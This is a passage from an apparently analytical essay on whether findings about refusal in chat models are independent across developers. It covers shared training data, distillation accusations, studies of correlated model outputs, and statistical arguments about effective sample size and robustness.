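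Some developers reuse each other's training data. When Ai2 removed benchmark questions from its data for Olmo 3, it found many of them in Google's Flan and NVIDIA's Nemotron data. The Korean developer Motif cites NVIDIA's post-training collection in *Motif 3* (2026), although the citation doesn't show that Motif trained on it.

A developer can pick up another developer's refusals by reusing its data for other purposes. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), researchers testing their own multilingual safety data used Ai2's public dataset, Dolci, for general instructions. They first removed every example derived from WildGuardMix and every reply that opened with a refusal. Without this step, they would have trained their model on Ai2's refusals as well as their own.

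Base models may see some of this data before post-training begins. Ai2 includes instructions and chains of thought in midtraining, a late stage of pretraining that uses a smaller, more carefully chosen set of texts. It compared two mixes with the same number of tokens, and the one with this data raised the average base-model score from 48.8 to 50.7. Ai2 left out the chat template's special markers because models trained with them printed the markers in their answers, which reduced the score on one mathematics test from 49 to zero. A base model that has never seen a chat template can therefore have learned from many examples of an assistant's answers.

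### Synthetic data from other models

Developers also use other companies' models to write training data. NVIDIA documents this in unusual detail for Nemotron 3 Ultra:

| Type of training data | Models that wrote the answers | Developers of those models |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive programming | gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI |
| Mathematics | DeepSeek-V3.2 and its Speciale variant | DeepSeek |
| Fixing software issues | MiniMax-M2.5, Qwen3-Coder-480B | MiniMax, Alibaba |
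| Web search | gpt-oss-120b, MiniMax 2.1 and 2.5, GLM 5.1 | OpenAI, MiniMax, Z.ai |
| Multi-turn chat | GLM-5 | Z.ai |

Models from at least five other developers contributed to a single NVIDIA chat model. Their contributions included about 3.5 million programming examples and 3.7 million mathematics examples. For Nemotron 3 Super, NVIDIA also used Moonshot's Kimi K2. A researcher who finds the same behavior in Nemotron, DeepSeek and GLM models might count three developers, although NVIDIA trained its model partly on outputs from the other two developers' models.

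Much of this data probably contains few refusals, because NVIDIA often kept only answers that passed a check that a refusal would fail, such as whether a mathematical solution was correct or code compiled. The chat data is more likely to contain refusals. GLM-5 generated several replies to each prompt, and NVIDIA used a reward model to select the best one. If a user had asked for something harmful, that reply might well have been a refusal in GLM-5's style. The safety data is also synthetic, but NVIDIA's descriptions don't identify the model that wrote those answers.

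Developers can pick up chatbot text without meaning to. Gemma 4's pretraining data extends to January 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT's release, and by then people had posted a great deal of ChatGPT's output online. In post-training, Google removes "mistaken self-identification data", presumably examples in which the assistant claims to be another company's model. DeepSeek filters auto-generated and templated pages out of its web text to avoid model collapse, a loss of quality that can occur when models train on too much model-written text. These filters suggest that such text is common enough to worry about, but they don't show how much remains. Any that remains could help explain refusals in base models.

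Data vendors are another possible link between developers. NVIDIA worked with vendors on questions that take 50 to 100 web searches to answer, and trained a specialist model on professional assignments from AfterQuery, a company that supplies training data. A vendor that supplies several developers could give their models similar habits. This is plausible, but NVIDIA doesn't name the vendors' other customers, so there isn't much public evidence for it.

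### Distillation from competitors

The models in NVIDIA's list are open, but some developers have allegedly also trained on outputs from closed models, against the owners' terms. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It based the attributions on IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, with some confirmation from other companies. It also reported that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

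Other American developers have made similar complaints. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 requests to Gemini, and OpenAI sent Congress a memo accusing DeepSeek of copying American models, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

In September 2026 OpenAI accused Moonshot as well. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) describes a campaign to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. OpenAI counted 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users over two days in July, and the number of users had reached 15,000 by July 28, when it stopped the campaign. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot but was unsure whether all the activity was related. It published no technical evidence for the attribution.

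The strongest evidence that developers use American models' outputs comes from Chinese documents. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In a 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, using them to build 10,750 training examples in two languages, and training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further on those examples. In a 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training data in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. These accounts come from the researchers who used the methods rather than from a competitor. However, training a Qwen model in an experiment doesn't show that the released Qwen models learned from the same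 data.

Sources also disagree about how much distillation matters. A US official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that researchers saw a lack of evidence for the distillation claims about Kimi K3, and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations.

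Chinese officials defended distillation to their American counterparts as a standard technique. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that after US security agencies issued a warning in September, China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and the technique neutral and widely used. Distillation is indeed widely used, and Anthropic calls it legitimate when developers use it on their own models. Borrowing between the two countries also goes both ways. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers build products on Chinese open models. A student model can pick up its teacher's behaviors with or without permission, so permission matters legally but doesn't affect whether the two models are independent evidence.

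None of this shows that anyone copied refusal behavior. The reported campaigns mainly targeted reasoning, coding and tool use. The closest case is DeepSeek's alleged use of Claude to write "censorship-safe" replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, which Anthropic believes were meant to teach DeepSeek's models to avoid such topics. But if DeepSeek asked for such replies, they would reflect its own rules more than Claude's habits. DeepSeek also allegedly had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning, and those grades could pass Claude's preferences to another model even if DeepSeek copied no refusals.

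Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. If so, distillation would make refusal less similar between developers. But Anthropic offers no measurements, and the claim supports its case for stricter controls. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggested that the two reasoning models may have picked up a refusal pattern from DeepSeek-R1, a hint that refusal can also become more similar this way. Comparing the outputs of many models could show how common such inheritance is.

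The dates also limit what these cases can explain, because Arditi and colleagues published their refusal result in mid-2024, before the campaigns described here and the earliest paper in Reuters' examples. Distillation from ChatGPT may have influenced some of their thirteen models too, but these reports aren't evidence of it. The reports are more relevant to replications on newer models.

### Do recipes converge because they work?

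Shared recipes might seem less of a problem if developers would have arrived at them independently. Octopuses and vertebrates evolved similar eyes separately, because a lens that focuses light on a retina is a good way to see. Perhaps SFT followed by some kind of reinforcement learning is likewise a good way to turn a text predictor into an assistant, and any competent developer would end up using it.

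If so, a finding that depends on the recipe would be more general than it first appears. We should expect it in future assistants, even those built by developers who had never seen today's papers, as long as the developers started from similar base models and wanted similar behavior. We would also learn from the recipe that language models respond especially well to this kind of training.

Even if developers shared no training methods or data, it wouldn't follow that the pretraining objective produces a finding replicated across their chat models. Refusal is useful to any company that offers an assistant to the public, so developers could each train for it independently. A base model, or a model trained only to predict protein sequences, has had no comparable pressure to refuse.

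The argument also explains shared methods better than shared details. Every successful developer plausibly needs some way of rewarding good answers, but it's much less plausible that they all need their models to open refusals with "I'm sorry". The usefulness of reinforcement learning doesn't explain why such stock phrases recur, and the refusal direction may depend partly on them.

To tell independent discovery from copying, we can first check who knew about a method and when. This is clear for several recent methods because the developers cite their sources. NVIDIA, for example, did not invent GRPO independently of DeepSeek. But developers can copy a method and keep it because it works. NVIDIA's two rounds of distillation from specialists raised its BrowseComp score from 31.0 to 44.4, and its score on Terminal Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks, from 44.5 to 54.0. These gains are a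 good reason to keep the method, but they show only that it improved on what NVIDIA had before, not that it beats methods nobody has tried.

Shared details with no apparent use are better evidence of copying than useful ones. Vertebrate eyes have a blind spot where the optic nerve passes through the retina, while octopus eyes don't. The blind spot doesn't help an animal see, so its presence across vertebrates points to a common ancestor. Among chat models, the equivalents would be identical refusal sentences, the same odd mistakes, or a model that introduces itself as another company's assistant. The Qwen and Yi models from 2024 use the same chat template, and two developers are very unlikely to have invented the same arbitrary markers independently. The match is evidence only that the template was copied, since developers can adopt a common format without sharing any refusals.

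It would also help to know whether other recipes fail. If developers had tried many alternatives and kept returning to the same one, that would support the comparison with eyes. But for at least one part of training, several methods evidently work. Ai2 compared how developers extend the length of text their models can handle, and found that some used fewer than 20 billion tokens and others more than 800 billion. Llama 3.1's developers extended it before midtraining, Qwen's did so afterwards, and GLM 4.5's waited until after SFT. There may also be several workable ways to train an assistant, most of which nobody has explored because the published recipe is good enough.

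The most convincing evidence would come from a developer that reached the same recipe without access to other developers' papers, data or models. Such a developer would be hard to find, since so much of this material has been public since 2022. Researchers can instead change the recipe while keeping the base model fixed, and check whether the finding still holds.

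## Do models from different developers behave more alike than chance?

Developers disclose only some of what they share, so researchers also look for evidence of common origins in what models write. Models from different developers give the same answers, including the same wrong ones, more often than they would by random guessing. How much more often depends heavily on what a study counts as chance, and researchers can't tell the cause from the excess alone.

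### Family trees from outputs

Biologists estimate how closely two populations are related by comparing how often variants of the same genes, called alleles, occur in each. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, adapted this method to language models. A prompt, such as the opening of a solution to a mathematics problem, takes the place of a gene, and the model's continuation takes the place of an allele. Models split words into tokens differently, so the researchers compared only the first four characters of each continuation. The similarity of two models is

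$$S = \frac{\sum_{g}\sum_{a} P_1(a|g)\,P_2(a|g)}{\sqrt{\sum_{g}\sum_{a} P_1(a|g)^2 \;\sum_{g}\sum_{a} P_2(a|g)^2}},$$

where $P_1(a|g)$ is how often the first model continues prompt $g$ with $a$. It equals 1 when both models produce the same continuations equally often and 0 when they have none in common. If one model splits 80–20 between two continuations of a single prompt and the other splits 50–50, $S$ is about 0.86. Yax and colleagues settled on 128 prompts with 32 continuations each, converted similarity to a distance, $-\log S$, and used a standard algorithm to draw a tree.

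PhyloLM, which infers family trees of models from similarities in their outputs, correctly reconstructed the tree for five Mistral-family models whose ancestry was public. With programming prompts, it got the branches right but put the root in the wrong place. Across 111 open and 45 closed models, most families formed recognizable clusters.

The OPT, Pythia and Falcon models are exceptions, since they come from different developers but were mixed together in the tree. Yax and colleagues note that OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models were each trained on a version of Common Crawl. Models can therefore appear related because they were pretrained on similar text. The distances also predicted benchmark scores for families left out when fitting the predictor, with an average correlation of 0.68 between predicted and actual scores, so two models may be close partly because they are about equally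 capable.

Chat models are harder to compare this way because their templates add markers around each prompt, so two models no longer continue exactly the same text. Yax and colleagues drew a separate tree for these models and warned that the markers could distort it.

### Shared wrong answers

Two good models will often agree because both are right. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) therefore counted how often two models chose the same answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

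| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

Each HELM question has three wrong options, so the chance rate is one in three. The rate is lower on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have nine wrong options. Every pair of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard exceeded the chance rate, as did 97.5% of pairs on HELM.

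On HELM, having the same developer made little difference to how often two models chose the same wrong answer. In Kim and colleagues' regression, two models of average accuracy from different companies did so about 60% of the time, and coming from the same company added 2.2 percentage points. Accuracy mattered more, with predicted agreement rising to about 74% for models from different companies if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared company added 6.6 points and a shared base architecture added 7.6.

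In one unusual case, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Agreement this close probably comes from an undisclosed connection or a mix-up in the leaderboard's data.

Random guessing is a weak baseline because exam writers choose wrong options that look right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, often because one option was especially tempting. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models missed. If the models had guessed randomly, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular wrong answer. The actual share was spread fairly evenly between 23% and 100% across questions, probably because some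 questions had one especially tempting wrong answer and others had several plausible ones.

Differences in difficulty between questions also make models agree more often. Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right or both wrong on $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of questions. Now suppose that half the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and that each model independently gets 60% of the others right. Their accuracy is still 80%, but they now match on 76% of questions. Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that there is no neutral answer to how much agreement is too much, because the answer depends on the baseline and on which models and questions a researcher includes.

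Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for accuracy with a measure called CAPA:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the average probability that the two models pick the same option, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is that probability for two unrelated models with the same accuracies as these two. For two fully confident models that get 60% of four-option questions right, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is about 0.41. If they agree on 60% of questions, $\kappa$ is about 0.32. A $\kappa$ of zero means the models agree no more than chance.

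Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. On both sets of questions, similarity was higher in the more accurate groups. Similarity was about the same for easy and hard questions, with a slight rise for the hardest, so they concluded that difficulty was not a major cause of the trend. But they calculated the chance rate by assuming that unrelated models spread their errors evenly over the wrong options, so a wrong option that attracts many models can still inflate the measure.

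Mistakes in the answer key could also explain part of the trend. If 2% of a test's official answers are wrong, every model that knows all the true answers scores 98%, and these models' "errors" are identical if each question has only one true answer. A weak model's errors come mostly from the model rather than the key. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), a study of rough numerical estimates, checked for this problem and flagged 5.5% of the answers in its key as possibly wrong. Removing them changed the average error only slightly, so a faulty key was not the main source of shared errors there. The multiple-choice leaderboards would need a similar check.

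### How much does changing developer help?

A researcher who wants independent evidence might reasonably add a model from a new developer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how much this reduces shared errors, using 15 open models from five families. The models judged claims such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two", and the researchers counted how often two models accepted the same false claim. That rate is

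$$e_1 e_2 + r\sqrt{e_1 e_2\,(1-e_1)(1-e_2)},$$

where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts and $r$ is the correlation between their errors. The first term is the overlap that would occur if the errors were independent.

Gorbett and colleagues also read the models' judgments from their activations. One of their methods, the mass-mean probe, starts from the difference between average activations on true and false claims, much as researchers compute the refusal direction. With this method, the correlation between errors was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families, so most of the correlation remained across families. The share of false claims that both models accepted was similar, at 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another kind of probe, the share was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them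 (8.4%).

If two models each accept 20% of false claims, reducing the correlation $r$ between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the share of false claims that both accept only from 9.8% to 8.2%, because both would accept 4% by chance even if their errors were uncorrelated.

Errors were at least as correlated across models in the probes of their activations as in their written answers. At matched rates of accepting claims, the average correlation was 0.28 for the probes and 0.25 for the text. This is some evidence that reading activations doesn't remove the dependence between models from different developers. The result is relevant to research on refusal directions, which also reads activations, although the study measured judgments of truth rather than refusal.

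In the study of numerical estimates, models from the same family were not distinguishably more correlated than models from different families. The errors depended strongly on the question, and all the models tended to miss the same questions in the same direction. Using a different developer's model therefore won't help much on a question that almost every model gets wrong.

### The Artificial Hivemind

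Most chatbot conversations have no single correct answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from WildChat and gave 100 of them to more than 70 models, each of which answered every request 50 times. They measured the similarity of two answers by turning each into a vector with an embedding model and taking the cosine between the vectors. Among the 25 models they discuss in detail, average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

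Some of the overlap was word for word. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Jiang and colleagues suggested shared data pipelines or contamination from synthetic data as possible causes, but said the exact causes were unclear because developers keep their training details private.

A similarity of 0.8 means little without a baseline. Jiang and colleagues reported that randomly paired answers from their whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Most of these pairs answered different requests, so they had no reason to resemble each other. Two people describing the same iPhone case would easily score higher. In the current version of the paper, they say the figure shows only the scale and is not a matched baseline.

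Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, built a stricter baseline from the original answers of 43 of the models. They paired answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and another to a thief. They identified different ideas in two ways, by grouping the vectors and by having Claude Fable 5 label the texts.

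| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different requests | about 0.11 | about 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas (labeled by Claude) | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same request, different ideas (grouped by vector) | 0.72 | 32% |

Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same request in the same language and format, but not all of it does. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61.2% of pairs of answers to the same request had a similarity score above 0.8, about two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas.

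That 61.2% comes from a test of how much individual models repeat themselves, so the remaining excess is not direct evidence that different developers' models converge. For different models, the closest comparison is between the averages of 0.71 to 0.82 and the new baseline's medians of 0.70 to 0.72, though it is rough because it sets means against medians and the models and requests differ. It suggests that answers from the least similar models are barely closer than answers with different ideas, while those from the most similar models are clearly closer.

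In a more direct comparison of models, Jiang and colleagues pooled 1,250 answers to each request from 25 models and took the 50 most similar, which came from about eight models on average. If every model wrote in its own distinct way, all 50 would come from one model. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated that the 50 would come from about 22 models if it made no difference which model wrote an answer. Eight lies between these extremes, but nobody has measured the number for 25 independent writers.

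The best-known example was a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues described two main groups of answers, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues found the river in 90.2% of the original answers they had and weaving in only 3.3%. The river also appeared in 80.5% of new answers from 15 Google, Anthropic and OpenAI models. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so models could have learned this preference from pretraining text without a shared post-training recipe. Answers about time were also among the least varied across the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

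Human answers would be a better baseline than the stricter baseline, which still consists of model answers. If post-training has given all chat models a similar style, their answers will be more similar even when the ideas differ, so comparing against this baseline understates the effect. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect answers from crowd workers but suspected that language models had written most of them.

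Other researchers have compared models with people. Kim and colleagues cite Wenger and Kenett's finding that models' responses on creative tasks resembled each other much more than people's did. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) measures agreement among models and among human readers on the same scale. These comparisons can show that models are unusually alike, but not whether pretraining or post-training made them so.

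### Measuring similarity by compression

Embeddings mostly capture what a text means. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, instead measured how similarly two models put their answers together. They used file compression, which shortens a text by exploiting patterns in it. If two texts share many patterns, compressing them together takes much less space than compressing them separately. The normalized compression distance between two texts is

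$$\text{NCD} = \frac{B_{\text{together}} - B_{\text{smaller}}}{B_{\text{larger}}},$$

where $B_{\text{together}}$ is the compressed size of one text followed by the other, and $B_{\text{smaller}}$ and $B_{\text{larger}}$ are the smaller and larger of their separate compressed sizes. If the texts compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and to 700 together, the distance is $(700-400)/500 = 0.6$. If they had more phrases in common and compressed to 550 bytes together, it would be 0.3.

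Length and letter frequencies also affect this distance. To remove their influence, Tieman and Markou shuffled the bytes in every answer, which keeps the length and the characters but destroys the order. They then subtracted the part of each distance that the shuffled texts could predict. A high score means that two models arrange their words and sentences more differently than length and letter frequencies would suggest. This step was necessary because the uncorrected distance was weakly related to shared errors in the opposite direction.

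The researchers computed the score for all 703 pairs of 38 models from their answers to 100 open-ended requests. They then ran the same models on ten unrelated benchmarks, asking each question five times. For each pair, they measured how often both models gave the same wrong answer and compared this with a chance rate based on how often the other 36 models' wrong answers coincided. This chance rate accounts for some wrong options being more tempting than others, which a rate based on random guessing would not.

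Pairs of models that wrote more differently tended to share fewer wrong answers. The average partial correlation was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122), after controlling for how much the answers differed in meaning, the pair's average accuracy and the gap in accuracy between the two models. The effect is modest, since a correlation of this size accounts for about 5% of the remaining variation in how the pairs rank.

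The relationship was negative on all ten benchmarks, but the individual intervals excluded zero on only four. It weakened to −0.128 and −0.106 when the researchers measured meaning with two stronger embedding models. It strengthened to between −0.248 and −0.279 when they removed each model's general tendencies and kept only what was particular to each pair, which makes it less likely that a few unusual models produced the result.

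Differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared errors after controlling for the compression score. The score also helped somewhat in choosing models to combine. Groups of five models chosen for different ways of writing got 11.4 of every 100 questions wrong by majority vote, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups.

Surprisingly, the way two models write casual answers helps predict which exam mistakes they share. A common origin would explain this, because similar training could affect both. Tieman and Markou suspect similar training data, architectures and pipelines, and possibly distillation, which some developers document, but they did not test these causes separately. Their chance rate comes from other current models, so any habit that all 38 share becomes part of the baseline. The study can therefore identify pairs that are more alike than usual, but it cannot show whether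 the whole group is more alike than it would be with independent training.

### What output similarity cannot decide

Shared pretraining text, similar post-training recipes, similar capability and the wording of the questions can all make models' outputs agree. A researcher who sees only the finished models' answers usually can't separate these causes. Comparing base models with their chat versions can help. Goel and colleagues did this for a few models of about seven or eight billion parameters, including Falcon3 Mamba, which is not a transformer.

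| Pair of models | CAPA, base versions | CAPA, chat versions |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 and Llama 3.1 | 0.042 | 0.173 |
| Falcon3 and Mistral v0.3 | 0.024 | 0.158 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Llama 3.1 | 0.017 | 0.067 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Mistral v0.3 | 0.011 | 0.058 |

The chat versions were more alike than the base versions in every pair, even when the architectures differed. In the larger sample, similarity also rose more steeply with accuracy among chat models than among base models. Goel and colleagues suggest that developers may have used similar instruction data. This is the most direct support these studies offer for a shared recipe, but it covers very few models, and the researchers did not compare the instruction datasets.

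The measure could also have produced part of the increase. CAPA uses the probabilities that models give to each option, so it depends on their confidence. Suppose two models favor the same option on every four-option question and are right half the time. If both give their choice a probability of 100%, CAPA is 1. If both give it 40% and each other option 20%, CAPA is only about 0.04. If post-training made the tested models more confident, their CAPA scores could have risen even if their preferred answers stayed the same. Repeating the comparison with only each model's top answer would test this.

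Agreement in outputs is also weak evidence about the mechanism behind them. Two models may refuse the same request because of different internal processes. Models with the same kind of refusal direction may also refuse different requests because their developers set different limits on what to refuse. A high similarity score is a reason to doubt that two models are independent evidence, but a low score doesn't show that their refusal mechanisms developed independently.

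## How much evidence does each further model add?

Chat models from different developers are related, so testing thirteen of them gives less protection against chance results than testing thirteen unrelated models would. Statistical methods can estimate how much less. The models also share the same possible causes of a finding, so testing more of them can't show which cause is responsible.

### Galton's problem

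In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a study of marriage and descent customs in 350 cultures. He concluded that institutions shift from the maternal to the paternal line as societies become more complex. The statistician Francis Galton objected that cultures can also resemble each other because they borrowed a custom or inherited it from common ancestors. Tylor's 350 cultures might therefore contain far fewer than 350 independent cases. Anthropologists now call this Galton's problem.

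Language models can resemble each other for both of Galton's reasons. Two sizes of Llama 3 have a common origin, and a developer that trains on another company's outputs is borrowing.

The anthropologist George Murdock tried to reduce the problem by sorting about 1,200 peoples into some 200 groups of closely related cultures and sampling across the groups. The refusal study could similarly keep one model per developer, which would leave four. But neighboring societies in Murdock's sample still tended to be alike in language, economy and politics. Choosing one model per developer has the same weakness, since developers also borrow from each other.

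### Related species

Felsenstein (1985), in *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method*, showed how badly treating related species as independent can mislead biologists. Suppose a biologist tests whether brain size and body size are correlated across eight species. A standard test treats the species as eight independent points, but if they are four pairs of close relatives, there are only about four.

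In his worst case, 40 species form two groups of 20 close relatives. Within each group the two traits are unrelated, but the groups have different averages. A standard test for a relationship between the traits gives a significant result across all 40 species, although the data amounts to about three independent points.

Choosing models at random doesn't make them independent. Felsenstein imagined two species that each give rise to 100 nearly identical ones. A biologist who picks 50 of the 200 at random still has, in effect, a sample of two. Someone who picked 50 chat models at random from a public repository would have the same problem if most of them descended from a few base models.

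Felsenstein made an exception for traits that adapt almost instantly to the current environment, for which ancestry no longer matters. Refusal might be a little like this, because it is useful to any company with a public assistant. But he added that two traits may then be correlated only because both respond to the same environment, which for chat models would be the market.

His remedy was to study differences between relatives. Two species of seal, whale or bat differ only because of changes after their lineages split. If changes in separate lineages are independent, so are these differences. The natural counterpart is to compare each chat model with its own base model, because any difference between them arose in post-training.

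Developers borrow heavily from each other in post-training, so the changes it makes in separate model lineages are not independent. Comparing the base and chat versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma can show that post-training made a difference in each, but it doesn't provide three independent tests of what post-training does in general.

### Effective sample size

Statisticians express this loss of information as an effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would carry as much information as a set of related ones. Suppose a researcher takes one measurement from each of $n$ models. Every measurement has variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair of models has correlation $r$. The variance of the average is then

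$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1 + (n-1)\,r\bigr].$$

The term in brackets is called the design effect. With independent models it equals one, and the variance is just $\sigma^2/n$. Dividing $n$ by the design effect gives the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

Thirteen models with a correlation of 0.3 provide as much evidence as $13/4.6$, or about 2.8, independent models. With a correlation of 0.8, they provide as much as $13/10.6$, or about 1.2.

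| Number of models | Effective number if r = 0 | If r = 0.3 | If r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 13 | 13 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 50 | 3.2 | 1.2 |

The effective number of independent cases can never exceed $1/r$, where $r$ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.3, a second model adds about half an independent case, a fourteenth adds about 0.03, and a million models would count as only about 3.3 independent cases.

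These correlations are illustrative, because nobody has measured the relevant one for refusal directions. The thirteen results can't be used to estimate it, because they were all positive and show no variation. The correlation would also depend on what researchers measured. Adding the direction had a far stronger effect in Llama 3 8B than in Llama 3 70B, so models could be closely correlated in whether they have such a direction but much less so in how strongly it works.

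The formula also assumes that every pair of models is equally correlated, which is unrealistic when the thirteen come from five families. A more general version divides $n^2$ by the sum of all entries in the models' correlation matrix. If models had a correlation of 0.8 within families and 0.3 across them, the thirteen would be worth about 2.4 independent models. Reducing the correlation across families to 0.1 would raise this to 3.7. The correlation across families has such a large effect because 66 of the 78 pairs are between models from different families.

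### Why a larger sample may not help

Effective sample size describes how precisely a sample measures something. It doesn't describe how well the sample distinguishes between explanations. For that, we can use Bayes' rule in its odds form:

$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{data})}{P(B \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(\text{data} \mid A)}{P(\text{data} \mid B)}$$

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, compares how probable each explanation makes the data. If it equals one, the data gives no reason to prefer either explanation.

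Suppose the refusal direction comes from either the pretraining objective or the shared recipe, and that under either explanation the chance of finding it in any model trained with the recipe is 0.95. The chance of finding it in thirteen such models is then $0.95^{13}$, or about 0.51, under both explanations. The likelihood ratio is exactly one, so someone who began with even odds should still have even odds, and finding the direction in a hundred more such models wouldn't change them.

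The thirteen successes count strongly against a fluke. If each model had a 50% chance of having such a direction, thirteen in a row would happen once in 8,192 tries. That result would then be about 4,200 times as likely under either serious explanation as under the fluke.

If correlation between the models makes the thirteen worth only 2.8 independent successes, the ratio drops to roughly $(0.95/0.5)^{2.8}$, or about six to one. This is rough, since the formula for effective sample size applies to averages and not odds, but it shows how much the case against a fluke depends on independence. The comparison between objective and recipe doesn't depend on independence, because its likelihood ratio is one and stays at one however many models we count.

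Suppose the next model was trained without the recipe. Suppose also that the finding has a 0.9 chance of appearing in it if the objective causes the finding, and a 0.2 chance if the recipe does. The second figure is above zero because the model might have learned to refuse in some other way, such as from chatbot conversations in its pretraining text.

- If the finding appears, the likelihood ratio is $0.9/0.2$, and even odds become 4.5 to 1 in favor of the objective.
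- If it doesn't appear, the ratio is $0.1/0.8$, and even odds become 1 to 8.

These probabilities are also illustrative, and the conclusion doesn't depend on their exact values. Testing one model for which the explanations predict different results is more useful for this question than testing any number of models for which they predict the same result.

### When agreement is an illusion

Philosophers of science have argued for decades about why agreement between different methods should count as evidence. They call a result robust if it persists through changes in method or assumptions. In 1966 the biologist Richard Levins recommended studying a problem with several simplified models that make different false assumptions. If they all give the same result, he wrote, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies."

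Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, explained why agreement across methods should count as evidence. If each of $m$ methods has a chance $p_0$ of misleading us, and they fail independently, the chance that all of them mislead us is $p_0^m$. For thirteen methods that each fail 20% of the time, that is about one in 1.2 billion. But if there is also a 5% chance of a shared flaw that makes every method fail, the chance that all of them mislead us is at least 5%, however many methods we add.

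Wimsatt called agreement of this kind "illusory robustness", and his main example closely parallels the refusal study. Biologists had built twelve mathematical models of group selection, in which natural selection acts on whole groups as well as individuals. Nearly all of them predicted that group selection would rarely matter. The biologist Michael Wade then tested it on flour beetles and found that it was strong enough to overwhelm individual selection in the opposite direction.

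Wade re-examined the twelve models and found five assumptions that many of them shared. All five were unrealistic, and each made group selection look weaker. Every model used at least three of them, and five models used all five. Some of the biologists who built the models had been sympathetic to group selection, so a shared prejudice against it doesn't explain the agreement. Wimsatt blamed a common habit of thinking of groups as mere collections of individuals.

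Nothing suggests that the refusal results are wrong, as the group selection models were. But researchers could have measured all thirteen chat models correctly and still be mistaken about models trained in another way. The group selection example is more useful as a warning about counting, because twelve models by different people seemed like a lot of evidence until someone ran an experiment that didn't depend on their shared assumptions.

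### Orzack and Sober's criticism

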